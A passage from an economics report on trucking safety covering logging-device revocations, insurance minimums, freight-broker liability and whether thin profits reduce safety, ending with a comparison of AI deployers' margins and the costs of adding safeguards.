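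Each revocation also burdens carriers that bought the device in good faith. According to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026), they have 60 days to replace it, after which an inspector may order their drivers off the road. Until carriers replace the device, drivers may have to go back to paper logs.

Researchers found that dozens of registered ELDs may run on the same few software platforms, according to *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (Wilkens, 2026). If a revoked device's fault is in the shared software, a carrier can replace the device with one that is sold under another name but has the same fault.

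In December 2025 FMCSA began checking applications before listing a device. Staff now verify the supplier's contact details, the technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with lists of current and revoked products. This should make it harder for a banned supplier to return under a new name. But suppliers still certify their own devices, and checking documents and pictures would not reveal that a supplier's support staff erase driving time.

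In November 2026, ATA published a plan to replace self-certification with independent certification, which Canada already requires. ATA thought FMCSA could carry out three of the plan's six recommendations fairly quickly without new regulations. ATA's larger members and honest small carriers both have an interest in this change, because a competitor that breaks the hours rules can offer lower prices. *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that ATA and OOIDA both supported the November removals.

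Independent certification would catch devices that never met the standard, but it would do less to stop a supplier from submitting a sound device for testing and editing its customers' logs afterwards. ATA's plan therefore also calls for better fraud detection and closer supervision of suppliers once their devices are on sale. The same problem could arise with an AI safeguard that a deployer can switch off after a test.

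## Insurance minimums and the liability of freight brokers

With a device mandate, a regulator has to choose the equipment and enforce the rule, which can be hard, as the logging-device rule showed. Liability leaves the choice of equipment to the carrier. If courts made carriers pay for all the harm they cause, the share *s* in the adoption condition would be 100%. Carriers would then have reason to buy every device worth having, without a separate rule for each, but only if they were able to pay for that harm.

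### The judgment-proof argument

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes what happens when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p*(*x*) falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *H*. The total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)·*H*, and the right amount of care minimizes this total. A firm that must pay for every accident it causes, and has the money to do so, faces the same total, so it chooses the right amount of care without a regulator.

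Suppose the firm's assets, *y*, are smaller than *H*. A court can take no more than *y*, so the firm's expected cost is only *x* + *p*(*x*)·*y*. Any reduction in risk saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. The fewer assets a firm has, the less care it takes, and if its assets are below a certain level, it takes none.

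This version assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes an accident. Liability for American truck crashes usually depends on negligence, so a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives a stronger incentive, because a careful firm is not liable at all. Suppose a $3,000 device cuts the chance of a $5 million crash from 0.5% to 0.3% over its life.

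- Under strict liability, the device saves the firm 0.2% of its assets on average, so a firm needs at least $1.5 million in assets before the device is worth buying.
- Under negligence, if courts consider it careless to drive without the device, fitting it saves the firm 0.5% of its assets, and $600,000 is enough.

A firm with $100,000 would not buy the device under either rule. Courts may also not consider it careless to go without an optional device, and then a negligence rule gives firms no reason to buy one.

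A firm with few assets has little reason to insure itself either. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell showed that the effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe how much care the firm takes. If it can, and sets the premium to match, the firm takes the right amount of care. If it cannot, the firm pays the same premium however it behaves. A fully insured firm then bears none of the loss from an accident, and in the model it takes no care at all. It would take more care with no insurance, because its own assets would be at risk.

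### A one-truck firm and a $5 million crash

Federal law requires most firms that haul general freight for hire across state lines to have at least $750,000 of liability cover. Suppose a one-truck firm has that much cover and $100,000 of assets that a court could reach. If it is liable for a crash that does $5 million of harm, its insurer pays $750,000 and the firm pays $100,000. The remaining $4.15 million, or 83% of the harm, falls on the victims, their health insurers and public programmes.

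The table shows what the $3,000 device above is worth to this firm, assuming the firm is liable for the crash whether or not it uses the device. The device is worth $10,000 to society (0.002 × $5 million).

| Liability cover | Harm nobody pays the victims for | Value to the firm if the premium fully reflects the device | Value to the firm if the premium ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $4.9 million | $200 | $200 |
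| $750,000 | $4.15 million | $1,700 | $200 |
| $3.7 million | $1.2 million | $7,600 | $200 |
| $5 million | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

With $750,000 of cover, the firm would turn down the device even if its insurer passed on all the savings. With full cover, the device would be a bargain if the firm's premium reflected it, but worth nothing to the firm otherwise. Raising the minimum would compensate victims better either way, but it would make trucks safer only if insurers charged less for safer trucks.

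The firm's real incentive is stronger than the table suggests. An owner-operator who crashes may die, or may survive but lose the truck and months of work. Most crashes also cause far less than $750,000 in harm, so the limit does not affect them. The shortfall matters most for a device such as automatic emergency braking, whose main benefit is preventing rare, deadly crashes at high speed.

### A minimum that dates from 1985

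The $750,000 minimum took effect on January 1, 1985. FMCSA told Congress in 2014 that the lawmakers behind it had expected crash costs to change and the Department of Transportation to adjust the figure periodically, but the department never has. In a later report to Congress, FMCSA (2026) calculates that the minimum would have been about $2.2 million in 2024 if it had kept up with general inflation, and $3.7 million if it had kept up with medical costs. For comparison, the department values one avoided death at $13.2 million when it evaluates new rules, although courts do not use that figure.

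A 2013 study by the department's Volpe research centre estimated that fewer than 1% of truck and bus crashes do more harm than the required insurance covers. In the same year, ATA examined data from two of the ten largest truck insurers and estimated a 0.73% chance that a claim exceeds $1 million and a 0.31% chance that it exceeds $2 million. It also found that 83% of heavy-truck policies had a limit of exactly $1 million, and only 6.5% had a lower one. The typical carrier therefore buys somewhat more cover than the law requires. For the one-truck firm above, however, $1 million of cover would raise the value of the device only to $2,200.

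But the rare large claims account for much of the money. The Trucking Alliance, a coalition of freight companies that wants a higher minimum, tracked 8,692 settlements by its members between 2005 and 2011. If every member had carried only $750,000 of insurance, 42% of the money would have been above the limit. A small share of crashes can account for this much. If 99 crashes cost $50,000 each and one costs $5 million, only 1% of crashes exceed the minimum, but about 43% of the total cost is above it. The Alliance's percentage may be too high for small carriers, because plaintiffs demand more from companies that can pay more.

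FMCSA began to consider an increase in November 2014 and received almost 2,200 comments. It gave up in 2017 because it could not find out what higher cover would cost or how far claims exceeded policy limits. In its 2026 report, the agency describes the same difficulty, because insurers keep their data private and many lawsuits settle confidentially. This lack of data makes it hard for the agency to justify any new minimum.

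Some members of Congress want to raise the minimum themselves. A House bill would raise it to $5 million, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Safety groups support the bill, as does the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group whose members would gain from larger payouts. In May 2026, Representative Jesús García offered an amendment, *Fair compensation for truck crash victims act* (2026), that would also adjust the minimum for medical inflation every five years.

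OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, has long opposed raising the minimum. It argues that existing cover is enough for more than 99% of crashes, and that higher premiums would drive small firms out of business without preventing crashes. The first argument is accurate but leaves out the people in the remaining crashes. The second is stronger. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, accepts that such requirements can keep out firms that have few assets but whose work is worth the risk. If an insurer cannot tell a careful one-truck firm from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and the careful firm may be the one that leaves the market.

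### When premiums reward safety

Shavell expected insurers to reward equipment more readily than behaviour, because an insurer can easily check whether a customer has installed a device but not how carefully the customer works. Truck insurers have been slower to reward equipment than this suggests. They have generally waited for a fleet's claims to fall before cutting its premium.

A record of past claims measures safety reasonably well for a large fleet, but for a small one it mostly reflects luck. An insurer that looks only at one truck's claims therefore cannot tell whether a device has made the truck safer. This puts the owner in the last column of the table, where the device is worth $200.

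An insurer could do better by comparing thousands of trucks with and without a device and giving a discount from the first day. It would need to know that drivers had not switched the device off and that the carriers using it were not already more careful. It might also hesitate to pay for research that its competitors could copy. Large fleets can avoid the problem by choosing a high deductible, which lets them keep the savings from each crash they prevent. A one-truck firm cannot do this, because it could not pay a deductible larger than its assets.

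Premiums can still improve safety by making dangerous carriers too expensive to run. FMCSA cites a 2019 study, *U.S. Motor Carrier Exit*, which found that carriers with higher crash rates were more likely to leave the industry. But some come back as "chameleon carriers", firms that close and reopen under a new name to escape their record. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that 18% of new carriers with signs of being chameleons had later been in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new carriers. A chameleon sheds the claims history an insurer would use to raise its premium, and it may leave unpaid judgments with the old company.

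### Large verdicts against large carriers

A carrier with thousands of trucks can pay for nearly any crash, and large jury verdicts have become more common. ATRI counted 79 verdicts above $1 million in truck cases from 2005 to 2011 and 265 from 2012 to 2019, about three times as many per year. These verdicts give large carriers a reason to invest in safety that one-truck firms lack, and help explain why large fleets were the first to buy most of the devices described in earlier sections.

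But a large verdict encourages care only if more care would have avoided it. In 2014 a pickup lost control on an icy Texas highway, crossed the median and hit a truck belonging to Werner, one of the largest American carriers. One child died and another was paralysed. A jury found Werner liable in 2018, partly because its trainee driver was going too fast for the ice, and the judgment grew with interest to more than $100 million. The Texas Supreme Court reversed the judgment in June 2025, holding that the legal cause of the injuries was the pickup's sudden swerve into oncoming traffic, not the truck's speed.

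Werner did not know for seven years whether it would have to pay. A carrier that expects juries to blame it for other drivers' mistakes has good reason to spend money on cameras and lawyers, but less reason to spend it on brakes.

### *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*

Shavell suggested that when the firm that causes harm cannot pay, the law can extend liability to a related party that can. This reduces risk if that party has assets to lose and some control over the firm. In trucking, that party could be the broker who chose the carrier. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of US freight.

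The U.S. Supreme Court case *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026) arose from a crash in Illinois, which SupplyChainBrain's *Supreme Court Ruling Reshapes Risk for Freight Brokers* dates to 2017. A truck carrying a load for Caribe Transport II veered off course and hit Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer, which was stopped at the side of the road. Montgomery lost a leg. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest freight brokers, had arranged the load.

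Montgomery sued the broker, C.H. Robinson, as well as the driver and the carrier, Caribe. When C.H. Robinson hired Caribe, FMCSA had rated it "conditional", the middle of three ratings. A carrier with this rating may operate but has inadequate safety controls. According to Montgomery, the agency had found problems with Caribe's driver qualifications, working hours, maintenance and crash rate. He argued that C.H. Robinson knew or should have known that hiring such a carrier was likely to lead to crashes.

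Two lower courts dismissed this claim without deciding whether the broker had been careless. A 1994 law bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of carriers, and Congress extended it to brokers a year later. The law has an exception for states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the exception covered a lawsuit against a broker, which neither owns the truck nor employs the driver.

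On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it does. Both sides accepted that ordinary negligence law is part of a state's authority over safety. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the opinion, read "with respect to" as "concerning" and reasoned that a duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. C.H. Robinson objected that this result is odd because the law has no such exception for brokers' trips within a single state. Barrett agreed that this was puzzling but replied, "Better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute." The ruling lets Montgomery's claim go ahead but does not decide whether C.H. Robinson was negligent.

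Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed but thought the case was close. In the brokers' favour, Congress had required carriers but not brokers to have crash insurance, which suggests that it did not expect crash victims to sue brokers. But the 1994 law deregulated the economics of trucking, not its safety. Federal rules require a broker to use a registered carrier but otherwise set no safety standard for choosing one, so without lawsuits almost nothing would govern that choice.

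Kavanaugh also said that carriers are in the best position to monitor the safety of their own trucks, and that brokers often cannot judge which carriers are safer. But brokers sometimes learn that a carrier is dangerous, he added, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to avoid it. He expected a broker that acted reasonably and hired a reputable carrier to win in court, but warned that it could still face heavy legal and insurance costs, some of which consumers would pay.

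### Which carriers brokers turn away

Brokers reacted within weeks. Claims Journal's *Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (2026) describes an Illinois broker, Daniel Ilg, whose staff used to choose from 15,000 to 18,000 carriers and now choose from just over 8,000. His firm used to rely partly on its experience with a carrier over many loads. It now applies fixed cut-offs based on government safety data because these will be easier to defend in court, not because Ilg thinks half of the carriers became unsafe.

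Other brokers look at a carrier's age. Transport Topics' *Small brokers and carriers face pressure after SCOTUS ruling* reports that one broker was considering requiring a year in business instead of nine months, and another already required a year. The head of the brokers' trade association said cautious brokers may avoid carriers with no federal safety rating, even those that obey the rules. By September, logistics firms were committing to established fleets, according to Wolfe's *The for-hire market is rewriting broker-carrier relations* (2026).

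Some of this should improve safety. A minimum age makes life harder for chameleon carriers, and Kenneth Johnson, chairman of the carrier and broker Leonard's Express, told Transport Topics that it was time for some "bad actors" to go. (His company is also large enough to benefit when they do.)

The same tests will also exclude safe small carriers, because a broker can lose far more by hiring one unsafe carrier than by rejecting a safe one when others are available. Government data are least reliable for the smallest firms. A one-truck firm that has one crash in a year has a rate of 100 crashes per 100 trucks, roughly ten times the average in the speed-limiter study, however careful its owner is. A reckless one-truck firm will have no crashes in most years. A new carrier cannot build a record if no broker will give it a load.

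The new tests also give carriers little reason to buy safety devices. The changes brokers have described concern carriers' ratings, records and years in business, not their equipment. Brokers, like insurers, would give a small carrier credit for installing emergency braking only if the carrier's record improved.

A second case has made brokers more nervous. In July 2026, a Texas jury recommended $604 million in damages against C.H. Robinson and two other defendants over a 2021 crash in Mississippi, in which a truck hit stopped traffic, killing four people. C.H. Robinson says the carrier had safely completed almost 270 loads for it and held the highest federal rating, which it kept after a review of the crash. A Dallas County judge has since confirmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, and the company has said it will appeal. If hiring a top-rated carrier does not protect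 a broker, Kavanaugh's expectation that reasonable brokers will win looks optimistic.

The plaintiffs in Texas argued that C.H. Robinson had screened its carriers poorly and had controlled the shipment closely enough to be responsible for the crash. Together, these arguments put brokers in a position that Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) compares to a tightrope. A broker that checks too little may be negligent, but one that supervises a carrier's drivers may become liable for whatever they do. The legally safest course for the broker is to screen carriers strictly before hiring them and then not supervise them, even if closer supervision would prevent more crashes.

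Many brokers are also too small for the threat of liability to matter much to them. Federal law requires a broker to post only a $75,000 bond, which covers freight charges owed to carriers, not compensation for crash victims. Transport Topics reports that many small brokers have no other coverage, and that two- or three-person offices may be unable to afford or obtain it. Such an office has about as little to lose from a $5 million crash as the one-truck carrier it hires. The shippers who hire these brokers may have more to lose, and Johnson expects them to move to larger brokers that can defend themselves in court.

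## Whether thin profits make carriers less safe

Carriers already underspend on safety because they don't pay for some of the harm they cause others, and low profits might make them underspend more. *A New Look at the Longitudinal Relationship Between Motor Carrier Financial Performance* (Miller and Saldanha, 2016) lists the ways this is usually said to happen: a carrier short of money may put off maintenance, push tired drivers to keep going, or accept loads that can't be delivered on time without speeding. Researchers have looked for this effect in trucking, but the clearest results come from airlines.

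### Airline profits and accidents

Early studies of airlines, including one by Devra Golbe in 1986, found little correlation between finances and accident rates. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, thought these studies had too little data to detect a correlation. They covered only a few years and only the main domestic airlines, and accidents are rare. The average airline in Rose's own data had 1.3 accidents a year, most of them not fatal.

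Rose studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Her model predicts an airline's accidents in a year as

expected accidents = *D* · exp(*β*·*m* + other factors)

where *D* is the number of flights and *m* is the operating margin in the previous year. The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience and the calendar year. Rose estimated *β* at −0.969. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) could therefore expect about 7% fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from a 14% reduction to no effect.

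When Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, she found a larger effect and estimated it more precisely. She also estimated the effect separately by airline size. The ranges below cover the different versions of her model.

| Size of airline | Accidents, per extra point of margin | Reported incidents, per extra point of margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2.0% to 2.8% fewer | 4% to 8% fewer |
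| Medium | 0.4% to 1.8% fewer | 1.9% to 2.7% fewer |
| Large | 0.7% fewer to 0.2% more | 0.7% to 1.4% more |

Incidents are hazards that stop short of an accident, such as near collisions. They are common enough to show that the effect of low profits differs by airline size, which the accident data alone could not establish. Airlines do not report every incident, but if struggling airlines report a smaller share of theirs, the true effect is larger than the table indicates. Even the small airlines in this study were big companies under close federal inspection, so we can infer little from them about a one-truck firm.

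*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Perhaps managers who are close to a target cut whatever they can to reach it, while those far from it have less reason to. If so, the risk depends on how close a firm is to its target, and a thin margin is not in itself a sign of danger.

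### Carriers' accounts and safety records

The evidence from trucking is weaker. *The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance* (Britto, Corsi and Grimm, 2010) combined the annual reports and federal safety records of 657 carriers from all the main parts of the industry. It found that carriers with stronger finances in one year had better safety records in the next. But Miller and Saldanha note that the study's models explained less than 15% of the variation in carriers' safety rankings, and that a 1988 study explained less than 8% of the variation in accidents. Other researchers found no significant link, and one study found that carriers whose revenue per mile rose between 1985 and 1986 had more preventable accidents in 1986.

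Miller and Saldanha thought the results were inconsistent because most researchers had looked only at a carrier's current financial performance, not at whether it was improving or declining. Two carriers may earn the same return while one is recovering and the other is in decline. Miller and Saldanha followed publicly traded carriers over several years and found that the level of financial performance and changes in it were separately linked to safety. But publicly traded carriers are mostly large, so the study is little help in understanding small ones.

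*The Effects of Trucking Firm Financial Performance on Driver Safety* (Rodriguez, Rocha and Belzer, 2004) reports that small firms with more cash, or assets they could quickly turn into cash, had better safety records. This fits the argument about credit, because an owner with money in the bank can replace worn brakes immediately. Small firms that spent a larger share of their revenue on labour were also safer. Higher wages leave less profit, so some of the safer small firms may have had thinner margins as a result.

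### The pay rise at J.B. Hunt

Low margins could also reduce safety if carriers that cannot pay well have to hire beginners. In February 1997 J.B. Hunt, a very large truckload carrier, raised drivers' pay by an average of 39.1%. *Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002) analysed the company's records on 11,540 drivers over a 13-month period before the raise and another after it. Truck News' *Driver pay linked to safety* reports that crashes fell from 1,535 to 783, counting any incident that caused an injury, a death or at least $200 of damage. In the researchers' model, each extra cent of pay per mile reduced a driver's probability of crashing by 11%.

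Besides changing pay, J.B. Hunt added a safety bonus and promised to send drivers home within two weeks of a request. It also began to attract experienced drivers, after typically hiring and training beginners. Drivers crash more in their first year in a heavy truck, so hiring more experienced drivers would have reduced crashes even if nobody drove more carefully.

Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, tried to separate the effect of pay incentives from that of drivers' experience. They allowed for experience and found that crashes also fell among drivers who stayed on after their pay rate rose. They concluded that both experience and incentives mattered.

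The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a review Congress requested, was more sceptical. Its committee noted that the main 2002 analysis lacked experience data for many drivers employed before the raise, and that J.B. Hunt's policy was to keep only the safest of those drivers. After reviewing this and other studies, the committee called the evidence that pay affects crashes "not persuasive".

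Newer studies of pay have produced conflicting results. Land Line's *Higher truck driver pay linked to fewer crashes* describes research by Belzer linking 1% higher pay to 1% fewer crashes at carriers operating within a single state. But Ryley and Belzer (2023), in *Compensation and crash incidence*, found that higher pay per mile could be associated with either more or fewer crashes, depending on a carrier's starting pay. They suggested that some carriers with higher mileage rates also leave more working time unpaid.

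J.B. Hunt's experience still shows how a weak balance sheet could matter. According to Truck News, the savings from fewer crashes covered at least 80% of the cost of the raise. Lower turnover may have covered some of the rest. A carrier with no savings and poor credit might not have been able to afford the raise while it waited for these benefits.

### More violations when prices are high

*The effect of firm size, asset ownership, and market prices* (Scott and Nyaga, 2019) found that independent truckers deliberately broke working-hours rules 34% more often when freight prices were at their highest than when they were at their lowest. If poverty drove these violations, they should have risen when prices fell. The study matched millions of logbook inspections from 2012 to 2015 with the local price of one-off loads. Paperwork errors did not follow prices, which makes it less likely that inspectors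 had become stricter. Drivers of large carriers' own trucks did not respond to prices.

In a slump, an independent driver needs money more but gains less from each illegal hour, and in these data the second effect was stronger. This result may not apply to maintenance or equipment, where a carrier saves money by doing less. Hours violations are also only weakly associated with crashes. In an analysis of large carriers, the National Academies found that doubling a carrier's federal score for hours violations was associated with 8% more fatal crashes, compared with 30% more for doubling its unsafe-driving score.

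In the recent freight slump, independent drivers probably had less reason to work illegal hours, while many carriers kept old trucks longer. Truck crash rates were down by 2026, according to Lockridge's article on insurance costs. That does not prove that thin margins are harmless, because automatic emergency braking was spreading at the same time and a slump may drive some of the worst carriers out of business.

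### After deregulation

The largest change in trucking profits came from the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, which relaxed federal control over prices and entry into the industry. Many new carriers entered, and prices fell. Belzer and colleagues report that drivers' real pay then declined for two decades.

Large trucks had fewer fatal crashes per mile at the end of the 1980s than at the beginning, according to federal statistics, although many people had expected deregulation to increase crashes. But roads and vehicles were improving, and deaths per mile fell for cars as well. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, also notes that Congress passed new laws in the 1980s to monitor the industry's safety. Given the national trend, deregulation probably did not make trucking much more dangerous, but crash rates might have fallen faster without it.

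Similarly, Rose found no increase in airline accident risk after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, even though her results link lower profits to more accidents. Both findings could be true if deregulation had little effect on profits, or if other improvements outweighed the effect of lower profits.

The link between finances and safety in trucking may also have weakened over time. Miller and Saldanha found significant results in most studies from the decade after deregulation, but in only half of the more recent ones. By then, carriers had had years to adjust to competition.

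### Other explanations for the link

Bad managers may both lose money and neglect safety. A study that compares different carriers in the same year cannot rule this out as the reason less profitable carriers have more accidents. Rose largely avoids the problem by comparing each airline with itself over time, since a badly run airline should have more accidents whether its profits that year are high or low. A new manager who changed both profits and safety would still bias the comparison.

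Crashes also cause losses, through repairs, higher premiums and lost customers. To separate this from the effect of finances on safety, studies by Rose and by Britto and colleagues used the previous year's finances, which this year's crashes cannot have affected. A firm that became dangerous two years ago could still have a crash that caused a loss, then another crash that the loss did nothing to cause. But airlines with more accidents than Rose's model predicted in one year had only slightly more than predicted in the next, so lasting differences of this kind cannot explain much of her result.

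Some routes are also more dangerous than others. Alaskan airlines had roughly three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, and a researcher who ignored Alaska's weather might blame the airlines' finances. Comparing a firm with itself over time solves this problem too, provided its routes stay the same. Researchers who compare truck fleets can allow for the type of freight, the carrier's home region and the miles per truck, but they rarely know which roads the trucks use.

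Inexperience is harder to account for, because a new company may lack good procedures and a new driver may lack skill. Researchers can find out a company's age, but FMCSA does not collect data on the experience of each carrier's drivers. That information is available only from a carrier's own records, as it was for some J.B. Hunt drivers.

The best test would use a change in profits that was unrelated to a carrier's behavior and did not alter the reward for driving an extra mile, such as a lump-sum tax refund that only some carriers received. None of the studies above meets both conditions. The market prices that Scott and Nyaga used are largely outside any one driver's control, but they change the reward for each mile.

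### Margin, size and inexperience

Small carriers break more rules. Before the logging-device mandate, inspectors found deliberate hours-of-service violations in about 11% of inspections of one-truck carriers, more than 5% for carriers with 21 to 100 trucks, and 1% to 2% for the largest.

Crash rates differ less with fleet size than violation rates do, at least among bigger fleets. The National Academies tracked 1,365 carriers with 100 trucks or more from 2009 to 2022. Each doubling in fleet size was associated with 14% fewer unsafe-driving violations per truck but only 5% fewer crashes. At that rate, a carrier with 1,000 trucks would have about 16% fewer crashes per truck than one with 100. Fleets with more violations can even have fewer crashes. Those made up entirely of owner-operators under lease had 32% more hours-of-service violations than fleets of employee drivers, yet about 5% fewer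 injury crashes.

These comparisons allowed for the carrier's age, so young companies do not explain the 5%. Inexperienced drivers probably don't either, since large truckload carriers replace their drivers faster than small ones do, so the cause is probably something else that comes with size. Walton College's *Miller Examines Trucking Safety Compliance* (2020) sets out two views: large carriers have more money to spend on safety, or they comply because inspectors and the public watch them more closely. Margins would matter a good deal if money explains the difference, but much less if scrutiny does.

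More than 70% of the variation in crash rates among the 1,365 carriers came from lasting differences between them. Trucking profits rise and fall with the freight market, so one bad year cannot explain most of the variation, though years of low profits might.

Rose's results give a rough idea of how much margins could matter in trucking. In 2025, less-than-truckload carriers had an average margin about 11 percentage points higher than truckload carriers. A gap that size would go with 20% to 27% fewer accidents if trucking firms behaved like the small airlines she studied, but would make little difference if they behaved like the large ones.

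The National Academies had no data on margins, and its sample excluded carriers with fewer than 100 trucks. Researchers would need crash rates, margins and drivers' experience for the same firms, including the smallest, to tell how much of the safety gap between small and large carriers is due to thin margins, how much to size and how much to inexperience.

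## AI deployers, their margins and the cost of safeguards

An AI deployer pays for computing each time somebody uses its product, much as a carrier pays for fuel on every mile. Once a company has written a traditional software program, serving another customer costs little beyond some server space. How closely deployers resemble carriers depends largely on how much of their revenue they spend on running the model.

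### Kinds of deployer

The deployers most like carriers resell a model developer's product through a thin interface of their own. 祝 (2026) describes one such company, Kuse, an AI workspace with no outside investors, in *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* ("Users and revenue, but AI apps are not a good business"), an article for the Chinese outlet LatePost. In early 2026 Kuse was gaining more than ten thousand users a day, and its founder was trying to slow the growth. Each new user got a free trial worth several dollars, and Kuse had to pay for the computing.

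Established software companies become deployers when they add AI to products that already make money. Figma and Canva have done this with their design software, and Duolingo with its language-learning app.

The largest group of deployers is probably ordinary businesses that buy their AI from someone else. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a survey by Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, includes case studies of a hotel, a coach company and an outdoor play charity. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that 28% of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. A carrier that uses a chatbot to answer shippers' questions is also in this group.

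Other deployers run open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. High bills pushed several firms to do this in 2026. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) gives the example of Harvey, which sells an AI assistant to lawyers and whose use of AI models rose twentyfold during the year. In August, Harvey released its own model, built by further training Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The coding assistant Cursor has a plan for India, at about $7 a month, that runs on Cursor's own models instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's (Popa, 2026, *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models*).

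### Which deployers have thin margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for these firms includes model fees and computing. In the table, Harvey's figures come from Constantin and Figma's from Fortune (2026). Duolingo's figure comes from AllMind AI's *A Look at Duolingo’s Margins*, and the rest come from the LatePost article.

| Deployer | Gross margin |
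| --- | --- |
| Cursor | −23% in the quarter to January 2026 |
| Kuse | Just above zero, after several price changes |
| Harvey | About 50% at the start of 2026, −50% by June, positive again after August |
| 20 fast-growing AI companies (average) | About 25% |
| Duolingo | 72.4% |
| Figma | 86% in the last quarter of 2025 |

Figma and Duolingo are not low-margin by this measure, although AI has made them less profitable. Figma's gross margin had been about 92% earlier in 2025. Its cost of revenue more than doubled that year to $185.5 million, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Cost of Revenue of Figma, Inc*, which compiles securities filings. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Canva is also profitable, but that it cut its growth forecast by a third after AI features cost more than expected and it slowed their release.

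The figures for private companies are less reliable. Harvey's come from an unnamed source and Cursor's from internal documents. The average of 25% is from Bessemer, a venture capital firm, which picked fast-growing companies. Margins also depend on accounting choices. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a gross margin of about 60% for 2024, but it had counted about $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research. If it had counted them as a cost of serving customers, the margin would have been negative. Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, estimates that application companies take 40% of the AI industry's gross profit, but he assumes that their gross margin is 40%, so his estimate can't be used to show how profitable they are.

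These numbers can't be compared with the trucking margins in the first section, which were operating margins and so also counted overheads. Even Figma made an operating loss of $117.3 million in one quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook* puts its operating expenses at $426.9 million, which implies a gross profit of about $310 million. By Figma's adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs, its operating margin was still 10%, down from the 16% that Figma (2026) reported for the first quarter. Much of Figma's spending was optional, including $167.3 million on research and development. A truckload carrier that earns 0.4% can cut little, because it spends nearly all its revenue on drivers, fuel and equipment.

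A deployer with a terrible margin may still have plenty of money. In June Harvey was spending about $1.50 to serve customers for every dollar they paid, yet it was valued at $15.6 billion and could have afforded almost any safeguard. Kuse, which has only its founders' money and its own cash flow, is much closer to a small carrier. Many thin-interface startups have low margins, but only those without rich investors are short of cash in the way that many carriers are. Established software companies are not low-margin. Whether an ordinary business that uses a chatbot is low-margin depends on its trade, since the chatbot is usually a small part of its costs.

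### Easy entry and powerful suppliers

Unlike a new trucking company, a new AI deployer needs no truck or operating authority, and it usually isn't required to carry insurance. *Bad news*, a TechRadar opinion article, says there are more than 70,000 AI companies and predicts that most will be gone within five years. If that is even roughly right, many of them have as little reason as a struggling trucking company to buy safety measures that pay off slowly.

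AI deployers have few model suppliers. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, products that carry out tasks such as booking or form-filling with little supervision. Nearly all relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Unlike truck manufacturers, which do not compete with carriers for freight, model developers compete with deployers for customers. Constantin mentions that Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf while building its own coding product. In August 2026 SpaceX, which has its own AI unit, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. OpenAI then moved to end its contract with Cursor. A deployer may therefore have to change models at short notice, which can disrupt its safeguards as well as its finances.

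### What each safeguard costs

The cheapest safeguards are those that come with the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and often filter their inputs and outputs. The deployer pays for these safeguards through the ordinary model fee. But the developer designs them for all its customers, so a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons may not detect when a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong dose.

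A deployer can add a classifier, usually a smaller model that reads each question and answer and blocks the harmful ones. If it costs a thirtieth as much per word as the main model and reads everything once, it adds about 3% to the bill. The delay may matter more, because the user has to wait if the classifier checks a whole answer before any of it is shown. Checking the text as it appears shortens the wait, but the user may read the start of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. A classifier that wrongly blocked 0.5% of conversations would also interrupt 50,000 in every 10 million. Truck drivers disliked automatic braking because of similar false alarms.

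Testing before release costs about the same for a hundred users as for a million. Either way, somebody has to write the test conversations, read the answers and fix the faults, and the deployer has to repeat much of this work whenever it changes the model. Incident handling is also mostly a fixed cost, because somebody has to be available to take reports, investigate them and switch a feature off, even in a month when nothing goes wrong.

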